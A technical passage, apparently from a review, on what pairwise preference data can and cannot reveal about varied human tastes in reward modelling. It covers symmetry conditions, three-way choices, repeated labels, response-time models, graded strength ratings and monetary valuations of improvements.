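Because $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the variance of a single choice, people who choose almost at random get the most weight and people with firm preferences get the least. With one feature of variance 1, someone whose coefficient is 10 has less than twice the influence of someone whose coefficient is 1. (The paper adds that a person's influence vanishes as preferences grow stronger, but under its Gaussian assumption the influence levels off.)

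### When majorities reveal the better response

Some populations are easier. Write each person's gap as $\Delta_n=\bar\Delta+e_n$, and suppose the deviations $e_n$ are symmetric, so that a deviation of 3 is as common as one of −3. The share is then $g(\bar\Delta)$, where

$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(t+e_n)] .$$

This function increases with $t$, and $g(0) = 1/2$ by symmetry. The share is therefore above one half exactly when the mean gap is positive, so a majority always prefers the response with the higher mean reward.

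Symmetry holds in the usual mixed logit, where coefficients are normally distributed. It fails in the example of the 70% who gain 1, because they are 3.3 above the mean and everyone else is 7.7 below it. Aouad and colleagues state the assumption for each response separately, but their proof needs it for the gaps between responses, which is a stronger condition.

The 60% example from Procaccia and colleagues satisfies the symmetry condition, since the preferences of two equally weighted annotators are always symmetric around their average. The annotators' labels identify which response has the higher mean, but not by how much.

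Standard training can rank responses in the wrong order of mean reward even when people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around the mean. Suppose half of the people give response A a reward of 6.5 and half give it −1.5, for a mean of 2.5, while everyone gives B a reward of 2 and C a reward of 0. A beats B 50.9% of the time and C 59.0% of the time, and B beats C 88.1% of the time. In each pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher mean reward. But B has the highest Borda count because it beats C so often, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

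Aouad and colleagues avoid this with what they call the sign estimator, which looks only at who wins. If $Y$ is 1 when the annotator chooses response 1 and 0 otherwise, it picks the scores $u$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}(u_1-u_2)\big].$$

It maximises the accuracy of the predicted winners and ignores how large the majorities are. If rewards are linear and feature differences vary continuously around zero, it recovers the direction of the average coefficient vector $\bar\beta$, but not its length or anything about the spread.

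Because the estimator discards the size of majorities, its error shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels instead of the usual four. This rate is still far better than those of methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes without assuming its shape, which worsen as the number of features grows. Finding the exact maximum is also computationally hard in general, so in practice Aouad and colleagues replace the sign with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training.

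The researchers tested the method on 200 "digital twins", language-model personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over another on 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a linear reward with 2,880 features to each persona's probabilities, treated the average of the 200 rewards as the true reward, and drew labels from random personas. With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated and true coefficients was 63° for standard training and 41° for the sign estimator. The estimate disagreed with the true average on 12% of pairs with standard training and 8% with the sign estimator.

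An error of 41° is still large. If feature differences were equally likely to point in any direction, it would mean disagreement on 23% of pairs, so the real pairs must mostly vary in directions that the estimator gets right. It is encouraging that the experiment did not force tastes to be symmetric, but the personas differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, and one language model played them all. Real annotators may disagree more, and less symmetrically. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas, the sign estimator's advantage grew.

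### Learning the average from small differences

Symmetry is not the only way to identify the mean. If rewards are linear in known features, a developer can compare responses that differ only slightly. For small $z$, the logistic function is close to a straight line, and its full expansion is

$$\sigma(z)=\frac12+\frac z4-\frac{z^3}{48}+\dots$$

With a single feature, the share is therefore

$$P=\frac12+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\beta]}{4}\,x-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\beta^3]}{48}\,x^3+\dots$$

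and its slope at $x=0$ gives the average coefficient. The next table applies this to the population of 70% who gain and 30% who lose, with $\beta=1$ for the majority and $\beta=-10$ for the minority.

| Difference in the feature, $x$ | Majority gains | Minority loses | Share choosing response 1 | Log-odds divided by $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 43.8% | −0.50 |
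| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 44.8% | −2.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 49.4% | −2.30 |

As the difference shrinks, the majority reverses and the last column approaches the true mean of −2.3. The impossibility results don't rule this out because they assume each person's rewards for a handful of responses can be any numbers, whereas here the linear formula relates large differences to small ones.

The smallest differences require the most labels. At $x=0.01$, it would take about 30,000 labels to put the log-odds two standard errors from zero, compared with about 370 at $x=0.1$. The method also assumes that annotators notice tiny differences. If they don't, the slope at zero reflects their attention as well as their tastes.

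### Opposite tastes cancel

The expansion contains the averages of $\beta$, $\beta^3$ and other odd powers, but not the average of $\beta^2$, which is needed to calculate the variance. Two populations can therefore have the same shares in single comparisons at every $x$ but very different spreads.

Let $x$ be the difference in length between two answers. In a divided population, 60% of people like length, with $\beta=2$, and 40% dislike it equally strongly. The share who choose the longer answer is

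$$0.6\,\sigma(2x)+0.4\,\sigma(-2x)=0.4+0.2\,\sigma(2x).$$

In a mostly indifferent population, 20% like length with $\beta=2$ and 80% don't care about it. This population's share is $0.2\,\sigma(2x)+0.8\times 0.5$, the same as the first population's. Both populations have a mean coefficient of 0.4, but the variance is 3.84 in the first and 0.64 in the second.

Opposite tastes cancel in this way with any number of features. Single comparisons show how many more people hold a taste $\beta$ than its opposite $-\beta$, but not how many hold each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove non-identification with the extreme case, where half of the people have coefficients $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$. Each option in every comparison then receives 50% of the choices, whatever $\beta$ is.

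This is consistent with econometric work by Hidehiko Ichimura and Scott Thompson (1998) and Eric Gautier and Yuichi Kitamura (2013), which identifies a distribution of tastes from choices between two options. In their models, a person chooses response 1 when $\beta^\top x$ is positive, and the noise is one of the random coefficients. The unit of each person's coefficients is arbitrary, so they can recover at most the distribution of $\beta$ up to scale, meaning the trade-offs people make between features.

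They need tastes to be independent of the features people see, and feature differences to cover every direction. They also need a restriction that rules out the cancellation. Ichimura and Thompson assume that all tastes lie on one side of some dividing plane, which is true if everyone likes accuracy at least a little. Gautier and Kitamura assume that no taste occurs together with its exact opposite. The difference between the number of people with taste $\beta$ and the number with $-\beta$ then gives the number with each taste.

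A parametric assumption can also identify the spread. If a single coefficient is normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$, then $\mathbb{E}[\beta^3]=m^3+3mv$. The shares identify both $m$ and $\mathbb{E}[\beta^3]$, so they identify $v$ unless $m$ is zero. An analyst who fits a normal mixed logit to pairwise labels may therefore get a precise estimate of the spread, but that estimate depends on the assumption of normality.

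### A third response restores the spread

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking people to choose among three responses. Offer the same two populations a long, a medium and a short answer, with lengths of 1, 0 and −1. Someone with coefficient $\beta$ picks the medium answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}\approx\frac13-\frac{\beta^2}{9}$$

when $\beta$ is small. This depends on $\beta^2$, so people who love long answers and people who hate them both avoid the medium one, and their choices no longer cancel.

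| | Divided population | Mostly indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer of two answers ($x=1$) | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Choose the medium answer from three | 11.7% | 29.0% |
| Make matching choices about length on two prompts | 79.0% | 55.8% |

About 30 three-way choices would be enough to tell these two populations apart, and no number of anonymous pairs would be.

The general result comes from Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. Chidambaram and colleagues restate it with four conditions. There are at least three options. The coefficients are independent of the features. The features of every option vary over an open set that includes zero. And the moments $m_l=\mathbb{E}\lVert\beta\rVert^l$ are finite and satisfy Carleman's condition,

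$$\sum_{l\ge 1} m_l^{-1/l}=\infty ,$$

which stops them from growing so fast that two distributions could share all their moments. Normal distributions satisfy it. Lognormal ones, which economists often use for coefficients whose sign they know, do not.

The next table compares the assumptions. Three are common to all three rows: rewards are linear in known features, tastes are independent of those features, and each person makes one choice.

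| Result | Options | Noise | Restriction on tastes | Variation in features | Distribution of tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichimura and Thompson; Gautier and Kitamura | Two | No fixed shape | No exact opposites | Every direction | Identified up to scale |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Two | Logistic, same for everyone | None | Any | Not identified |
| Fox and colleagues | Three or more | Gumbel, same for everyone | Carleman's condition | Small region around zero | Identified in units of the noise |

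The results are compatible because the counterexample for pairs consists of people with exactly opposite preferences, whom Ichimura and Thompson exclude, and because a third option makes such opposites detectable. Excluding them seems risky for preference data, since some people like jokes in an answer and others dislike them.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated annotators, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator chose once among three short self-descriptions. The researchers then trained a separate language model for each inferred personality, alternating between guessing which annotators shared a personality and retraining the models.

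| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, from pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Separate models, from three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, with true personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The figures are accuracies on new comparisons. Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but closed only a small part of the gap to the models trained with known personalities. Some of the gain could also be because a choice among three contains more information than a choice between two.

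### Several labels from the same person

A developer who wants to keep pairwise comparisons can ask each person about more than one prompt to see whether their taste carries over from one prompt to another. Repeating the same question instead measures how stable a person's answer to that question is. In the divided population, someone who picks the longer email will probably pick the longer recipe too, so 79.0% of people make matching choices, compared with 55.8% in the mostly indifferent population.

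*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of tastes. In its model, each person has a unit vector of coefficients $\theta$ and prefers response 1 when $\theta^\top q\ge 0$, where $q$ is the difference in features between the responses. The developer picks $q$ uniformly from all possible directions. If we average $q$ over one person's possible answers, replacing it with zero when the answer is no, the components perpendicular to $\theta$ cancel. This leaves $c_d\,\theta$, where $c_d$ is a known constant that depends on the number of features. Averaging over people and dividing by $c_d$ then gives the mean of $\theta$ from one answer per person.

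With two independent questions $q_1$ and $q_2$, the same argument applies to products. If $Q_2(q_1,q_2)$ is the share of people who answer yes to both, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top]=\frac{1}{c_d^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{q_1,q_2}\big[Q_2(q_1,q_2)\,q_1q_2^\top\big].$$

This matrix and the mean together give the variance of people's rewards for any response, so a developer could favor responses that people disagree about less.

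Two answers per person are enough to identify every moment of $\theta$, not just the first two. One answer per person identifies the average of any odd polynomial in $\theta$. Every even polynomial is a sum of products of two odd ones, and two answers from each person identify the averages of those products. The number of people needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of features. Ge and colleagues extend the results for several questions to noisy answers, including Bradley–Terry choices.

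The result for the mean needs only one comparison per person. It is consistent with the impossibility results because it assumes that $\theta$ has length one, which makes everyone care equally overall. In the population where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 10, this assumption changes the coefficients to 1 and −1. The mean is then 0.4 instead of −2.3, so the response that hurts the minority appears to have the higher average reward. The theorem identifies the mean correctly if people's preferences are equally intense, but we cannot use comparisons to check whether they are.

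Identifying the distribution of tastes also doesn't reveal any one person's tastes. Two answers from one person reveal almost nothing about that person's coefficients, even if pairs of answers from millions of people show how common each taste is. Chidambaram and colleagues show that to find an individual's coefficients, the developer needs that person's choice probabilities on at least as many distinct comparisons as there are features. With thousands of features, collecting that much data from most annotators is unrealistic. To personalise a language model, the developer would therefore have to combine a few answers from each user with what they know about the population.

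Smaller amounts of information can still reduce the bias in the mean. If gaps don't vary too much across people,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta_n)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_n),$$

so most of the error in a Bradley–Terry fit comes from ignoring the variance. Two labels from the same person carry information about that variance, and Shirali and colleagues use such pairs for an approximate correction to direct preference optimization. They also found a limit to this approach. Even with a label from every type of person on every comparison, a training loss that leads directly to the policy with the best average reward can use only the comparisons on which all types agree. To use the rest, the developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average them.

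Knowing who gave each label has had mixed results in practice. In the digital-twin experiment, where each simulated user supplied five labels, sorting users into two groups improved on standard training. Three or five groups did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all without using identities. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated survey respondents from four countries, each answering 32 questions. Separate models raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan, but lowered it slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. Both methods assume that people fall into a few distinct types, and both can group them poorly. Although the theorems show that the data contain the information, extracting it from a realistic sample is a separate problem.

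Developers who store annotators' identities can at least try later to estimate how preferences vary across people. Ge and colleagues observe that developers typically don't keep these identities when they collect preference data. A random code for each annotator would link that person's labels without recording a name.

### Subgroups with conflicting preferences

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, claims that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled pairwise data can't identify both the size of each subgroup and what its members prefer, however large the sample. It argues that developers should report how much their conclusions about subgroups depend on assumptions.

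For example, a 60–40 split between camps with opposed tastes for length produces the same shares choosing the longer answer as a 20% minority with a taste for length and an indifferent majority. But an analyst who knows that there are exactly two opposed camps of unequal size can recover both their sizes and their tastes. As the difference in length grows, the share choosing the longer answer levels off at 60%, the size of the larger camp, and the analyst can infer the strength of the taste from how quickly it levels off.

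The paper's simulations support a different point from its main claim. They fit one Bradley–Terry model to two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. The fitted coefficients are close to zero and predict the pooled choices well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but the error within each subgroup is about eight times as large. This shows that one reward function can't describe two opposed groups, which would be true even if the developer knew who belonged to each. A simulation can demonstrate a failure of identification only if it produces the same pooled data from two different populations.

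The proposed reporting standard is still useful. It asks researchers to disclose the composition of the subgroups, report estimates and their uncertainty for each, measure how far the data fall short of identifying them, and show how the results change under different assumptions about the mixture. The last item is the easiest to act on. A researcher who has estimated two camps from anonymous pairs could refit the model with a third, indifferent group and check whether the camps shrink while the fit stays the same.

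## Measuring how strong a preference is

A comparison label is the same whether the annotator barely preferred the winner or thought the loser was dangerous. This is the main reason anonymous choices can't identify the average reward gap across people. Developers can collect evidence about how strong a preference is by timing annotators, asking how much better the winner is, or asking what the improvement is worth in money or risk. All these methods place reward gaps on a scale, and how useful they are depends on whether that scale is the same for every prompt and person.

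### How long people take to choose

People usually decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, explains the choice and the time together. A person comparing two responses accumulates noisy evidence

$$W_t=v\,t+B_t ,$$

where the drift $v$ is the person's utility gap and $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 in each unit of time. The person chooses response 1 if the evidence reaches an upper boundary $b$ first, and response 2 if it reaches $-b$ first. More cautious people have higher boundaries.

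The expected value of $e^{-2vW_t}$ stays at 1, its value at the start. If $p$ is the probability of choosing response 1, then

$$p\,e^{-2bv}+(1-p)\,e^{2bv}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\sigma(2bv).$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of $2bv$. The expected evidence at the moment of choice is $v$ times the expected time, and it also equals $bp-b(1-p)$. The mean time is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

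| Boundary | Drift | Chance of choosing response 1 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 73.1% | 3.70 |

In a drift-diffusion model, choice probabilities depend only on the product of the boundary (how cautious the person is) and the drift (how strong the preference is). Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a hasty person with a strong preference from a cautious person with a weak one, but response times can. If the cautious person has twice the boundary and half the drift, their average decision time is four times as long.

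But the second person may have the same preferences as the first and think more slowly. Running the first person's decision process at a quarter of the speed produces exactly the second row, including the full distribution of response times. The model measures drift relative to the noise that builds up in one unit of time. Response times therefore put different people's rewards in a common unit only if everyone's evidence is equally noisy per second.

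### An average from one choice per person

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to estimate the mean reward gap of a varied population. Each person may have a different drift, but all share one boundary, which the developer doesn't know.

Response times can distinguish populations that have the same vote share. In the earlier population, 70% of people gain 1 from response 1 and 30% lose 10, so response 1 gets 51.2% of the vote, the same as if everyone had a gap of 0.05. With a boundary of 0.5, people in this mixed population take 0.23 units of time on average when they choose response 1 and 0.12 when they choose response 2. If everyone had a gap of 0.05, both averages would be 0.25.

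To turn such differences into an estimate, Echenique and colleagues look for a weight $w_b(t)$ that makes every person's weighted choice correct on average. If $Z$ is 1 for a choice of response 1 and −1 for a choice of response 2, the weight must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[Z\,w_b(T)\mid v]=v\quad\text{for every } v .$$

Once we fix a person's drift, the choice and the time are independent, and $Z$ has mean $\tanh(bv)$. The weight must therefore have mean $v/\tanh(bv)$. Only one smooth function does this for every drift:

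$$w_b(t)=\frac{\sum_{k\ge0}\left(\frac{c_k^2}{t}-1\right)e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}{\sum_{k\ge0}(-1)^k c_k\,e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}},\qquad c_k=(2k+1)\,b .$$

With a boundary of 1, the weights are as follows.

| Response time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.00 | 1.01 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

Fast choices get a large weight and slow ones get almost none. For each person, the weighted choice equals the drift on average, so its average over a population equals the mean drift, whatever the distribution of drifts. One choice from each anonymous person is therefore enough to estimate the mean drift.

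The boundary comes from the fastest responses. For a person with drift $v$,

$$L(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda T}]=\frac{\cosh(bv)}{\cosh\!\big(b\sqrt{2\lambda+v^2}\big)} .$$

When $\lambda$ is large, only very quick decisions contribute to this average. How often they occur depends mainly on how far the evidence has to travel, so $-\log L(\lambda)/\sqrt{2\lambda}$ approaches $b$ for any mixture of bounded drifts. Combining two values of $\lambda$ cancels the largest error:

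$$\hat b=\frac{\log \hat L(\lambda)-\log \hat L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}} ,$$

where $\hat L$ is the average over the observed times and $\lambda$ grows slowly with the number of labels. Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimated mean drift converges to the truth when they use this boundary in the weights. If rewards are linear in known features, and tastes are independent of the features people see, regressing the weighted choices on the feature differences recovers the population's average coefficients.

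This robustness reduces precision somewhat. If everyone has the same near-zero drift and the boundary is known to be 1, the weighted average has about three times the variance of an estimate based on choices alone. When people differ, however, the choice-only estimate converges to the wrong value as labels are added.

The simulations showed this pattern. In one set, all the simulated people compared the same two options, with a mean drift of 0.25 and a boundary of 1.25. In another, rewards depended on four features, and tastes followed one of four distributions. In each case, the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off, even though it used the true boundary, while the error of the response-time estimate kept falling. Estimating the boundary made the response-time estimate only moderately worse.

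The researchers also used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person, averaged the coefficients to get a target, and tried to recover its direction from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, while the choice-only estimate levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both methods did well, with angles to the target of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees. The target is imperfect, because each person's coefficients mix the strength of their preferences with their caution. The task also involved two numbers that people could read at a glance.

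### Caution, stray clicks and long texts

Annotators probably don't share one boundary. Echenique and colleagues show that if boundaries vary, the estimated boundary converges to the lowest one in the population. Suppose half of the annotators are hasty, with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 0.2, and the other half are cautious, with a boundary of 2 and a drift of −0.5. The mean drift is −0.15, and 64% of choices favour response 2. But with the weights for a boundary of 1, the cautious half's slow choices count as near indifference, and their average drift is estimated at only about −0.06. The estimated mean for all annotators is about 0.07, so the method picks response 1, whereas a simple majority vote would correctly pick response 2.

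Grouping annotators helps if the groups explain the differences in caution. The paper suggests estimating a separate boundary for each task type, interface or demographic group.

Accidental clicks cause a similar problem. If one response in a thousand is an instant misclick, $L(\lambda)$ can't fall below 0.001 however large $\lambda$ becomes, and the estimated boundary shrinks towards zero as the data grow. A developer would have to remove such clicks first, and the result could depend on the cutoff used to identify them.

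Reading time creates the opposite problem. If everyone spends the same fixed time reading before weighing the responses, the estimate of the boundary grows without limit. A version with three values of $\lambda$ corrects for this by estimating the fixed time as well. But reading time varies across pairs of language model responses. Two answers of 53 and 356 words take well over a minute to read at an ordinary speed, while a pair of one-line answers takes seconds. Echenique and colleagues leave random reading times to future work and suggest handling length by adding a feature to the drift. However, a linear feature pushes the drift towards one response, whereas a pair that is hard to read should slow the decision whichever response is better.

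Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, fix the boundary at 1/2 for everyone instead of estimating it. They train a transformer to infer a new person's rewards from examples of that person's choices and response times. Because the boundary is fixed, a careful annotator's consistent choices look like strong preferences. The authors argue that such adaptation is impossible from choices alone, but their proof covers only a simple transformer that converts an average of the labels into rewards by a fixed linear map. Under their Bradley–Terry model, enough choices by one person on varied pairs identify that person's coefficients, though response times help this particular design find them.

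### Using only the order of response times

A developer who doubts the drift-diffusion model can assume much less. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, assume only that a choice takes less time when the utility gap at that moment is larger. The exact relationship can be unknown, and so can the distribution of utility. Let $F_1(t)$ be the share of people choosing response 1 who have done so by time $t$, and define $F_2(t)$ in the same way. If

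$$(1-p)\,F_2(t)\le p\,F_1(t)\quad\text{for all } t,$$

then response 1 has at least as high an average utility. In other words, the number of people who have chosen response 1 must never fall behind the number who have chosen response 2.

To see why, let $d(t)$ be the size of gap that takes time $t$ to decide. The people who have chosen response 1 by then are those with $\Delta\ge d(t)$, and those who have chosen response 2 have $\Delta\le -d(t)$. The condition therefore implies $P(\Delta\le -d)\le P(\Delta\ge d)$ for every size $d$, and so

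$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\int_0^\infty \big[P(\Delta\ge d)-P(\Delta\le -d)\big]\,dd\;\ge 0 .$$

In the population where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 10, the minority choose response 2 early and the majority overtake them later. Neither response leads throughout, so the condition does not determine which is better on average. This is appropriate because people would choose in the same order if the minority lost only 2, and response 1 would then be better on average.

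If the gaps are distributed symmetrically, response times can also be used to tell which of two average gaps is larger. The comparison uses a percentile of the response times. When a share $p$ of people choose response 1, the percentile is the time by which a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of that group has decided. With a 75% share, this is the time by which a third of the group has decided. By symmetry, it is the time people take to decide when the gap is exactly twice the average, so a shorter time means a larger average gap. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to predict choices between options that nobody has compared. If people prefer Z to both X and Y, but the percentile time is longer for Z against X than for Z against Y, then Z's average lead over X is smaller, and people should prefer X to Y.

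They also show that data from standard drift-diffusion models, and from any model of this kind with symmetric utility differences, always satisfy the first condition when the better response is labelled 1. An analyst who relies on this condition therefore loses nothing if one of those models is correct. But the method needs many timed choices on the same pair, which preference datasets rarely have.

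### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies the same cautious idea to reward models. It sorts comparisons into groups, such as all those by one annotator, and ranks the comparisons within each group by a sign of preference strength, which may be response time, stated strength or agreement among annotators. This sign only has to increase or decrease with strength within a group, so it doesn't matter if one annotator is always slower than another.

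Let $s_j$ be the predicted reward gap in favour of the chosen response in the comparison ranked $j$th out of $k$. Training maximises the probability

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{l\ge j}e^{s_l}} .$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero that is always ranked last. This pushes the model to give chosen responses higher rewards and to make the gaps larger for stronger preferences. For a group with one comparison, the formula reduces to $\sigma(s_1)$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

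Ranking comparisons by strength of preference can provide more information than choices alone. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that, under reasonable conditions, a complete ranking of utility differences determines utility except for its zero point and unit. If one annotator's ranking includes comparisons from many prompts, it could therefore put the utilities for those prompts in the same unit. This works only if the ranking reflects the size of the utility differences. A ranking based on the annotator's confidence will place an obvious typo above a serious but subtle medical error.

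In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy and its estimates of strength with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, ranking by agreement among the four annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking by each annotator's stated strength, slight or clear, raised it by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Ranking by response time performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because the annotators also had to rate strength and write justifications, which added to the recorded times.

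Agreement among annotators is another form of the vote share, so the gain from using it doesn't require a new measurement of preference strength.

### What "slightly better" means

Asking annotators how much better the winner is seems more direct than timing them. Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the team then merged the top two grades and discarded the other two.

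Their alternative converts each grade to a soft label between 0 and 1. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. The key assumption is that the average label on each pair equals the true share of people who would prefer the response. Suppose that share is 80% and the allowed labels are 0, 0.5 and 1. Annotators could give 0.5 40% of the time and 1 the other 60%, which averages 0.8. These labels have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for yes-or-no labels, so a developer would need fewer than half as many for the same precision.

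Under this assumption, graded and ungraded labels give the same average training loss for every reward model, so with unlimited data they produce the same rewards. Grades make the estimate more precise, but they do not help determine the noise scale.

Grades can reveal more if they correspond to fixed amounts of reward. Suppose annotators say "much better" when they perceive a gap of at least 1. On a cooking question with a true gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1, 73.1% prefer the better response and 50% call it much better. On a medical question with the same gap but twice the noise, the figures are 62.2% and 50%. If $q$ is the noise scale, the two medical shares give

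$$\frac{\Delta}{q}=0.5,\qquad \frac{\Delta-1}{q}=0,$$

so $\Delta=1$ and $q=2$. The ratings show that the gap is as large as on the cooking question and that annotators merely found it harder to judge.

This assumes that "much better" means the same difference in reward on both questions. Fixed quality thresholds make the same assumption. If annotators require a difference of only 0.5 to call an answer "much better" on medical questions, the same shares imply a reward gap of 0.5 and a noise scale of 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) notes that thresholds that can vary by prompt can absorb any change in a prompt's noise.

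In the HelpSteer3 dataset, stronger preference ratings predict more reliable choices. When all the other annotators on a pair agreed on the winner but gave weak ratings, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When the others gave strong ratings, the remaining annotator agreed in all 2,065 votes. This could be because the gap between the responses is larger or because the noise is smaller. The result also doesn't show that the step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale is the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

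### Margins that don't cancel

Khorasani and colleagues also ask when known margins could determine a prompt's noise scale. In their model, a comparison $e$ has a reward gap $\Delta_e$ and a margin $c_e$, a fixed amount of reward assigned to its strength rating. The model produces the score

$$t_e=\frac{\Delta_e-c_e}{q},$$

where all comparisons for the prompt share the scale $q$. If we know the scores and margins but not the rewards, we can find $q$ exactly when the margins fail to cancel around some cycle of comparisons. The reward gaps always cancel around a cycle, so any remainder must come from the margins.

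For three responses, $\Delta_{AB}+\Delta_{BC}-\Delta_{AC}=0$, and therefore

$$t_{AB}+t_{BC}-t_{AC}=-\frac{c_{AB}+c_{BC}-c_{AC}}{q}.$$

Let the rewards of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0, with a scale of 2. If every margin is 1, the scores are 0 for A over B, 0 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. The left side is −0.5 and the margins leave a remainder of 1, so $q=2$. If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, all three scores are zero and any scale fits. This is because margins of 1, 1 and 2 add up the way reward differences do, so a change in the rewards can offset them.

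Existing data almost never meet the condition. After excluding records that compare a response with itself, the researchers found no suitable prompts among 6,765 in HelpSteer2 and only 12 among 22,756 in HelpSteer3. The theorem also requires known scores, which strength labels don't provide.

The training method therefore uses a small network instead to predict the scale from features of the prompt, using the differences between margins and the reward gaps of previously trained models. On one set of 800 prompts, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with this scale and with rewards adjusted for length won 65.3% of comparisons against ordinary direct preference optimization, with a reward model as judge. The same method with a constant scale won 56.6%. This suggests that the learned scale is useful for training, but it may not measure annotators' noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that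 without the length adjustment, prompts whose responses vary more in length can receive a larger scale even if nothing else differs.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Training a language model usually sacrifices quality on some prompts to improve it on others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 validation examples during direct preference optimization and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start. To judge whether such a trade is worthwhile, a developer has to compare the size of a gain on one prompt with the size of a loss on another.

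Their main theorem is that no training algorithm can always choose the best available model if its data record only which response to each prompt is better. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical question and the other cares more about the poem. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm chooses the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

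The theorem assumes noiseless labels. With noisy labels, the Bradley–Terry model would infer the size of each reward gap from the vote share, but this requires equal noise on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The vote shares are almost the same, although the stakes are very different.

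### What an improvement is worth in money

They propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Money provides a unit that applies to every prompt. If $w$ is the stated amount for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimises the average of

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2 .$$

They prove that, with complete data, this leads to the best available model. The proof assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning each extra dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how much they have or spend.

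Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from five annotators. Making these judgments took about 6% to 10% longer than picking a winner would have. One annotator valued replacing the answer "#NAME?" with a list of data structures at 6.34, and valued a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" at 0.13. The annotators stated these amounts but did not pay them.

In the most direct test, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could judge each model as a whole. A version of direct preference optimization trained on the stated amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary version. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the new version was right 92% of the time and the ordinary version 33% (they could both be right if the annotator was indifferent). This is good evidence that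 the amounts contain information about trade-offs that the choices lack.

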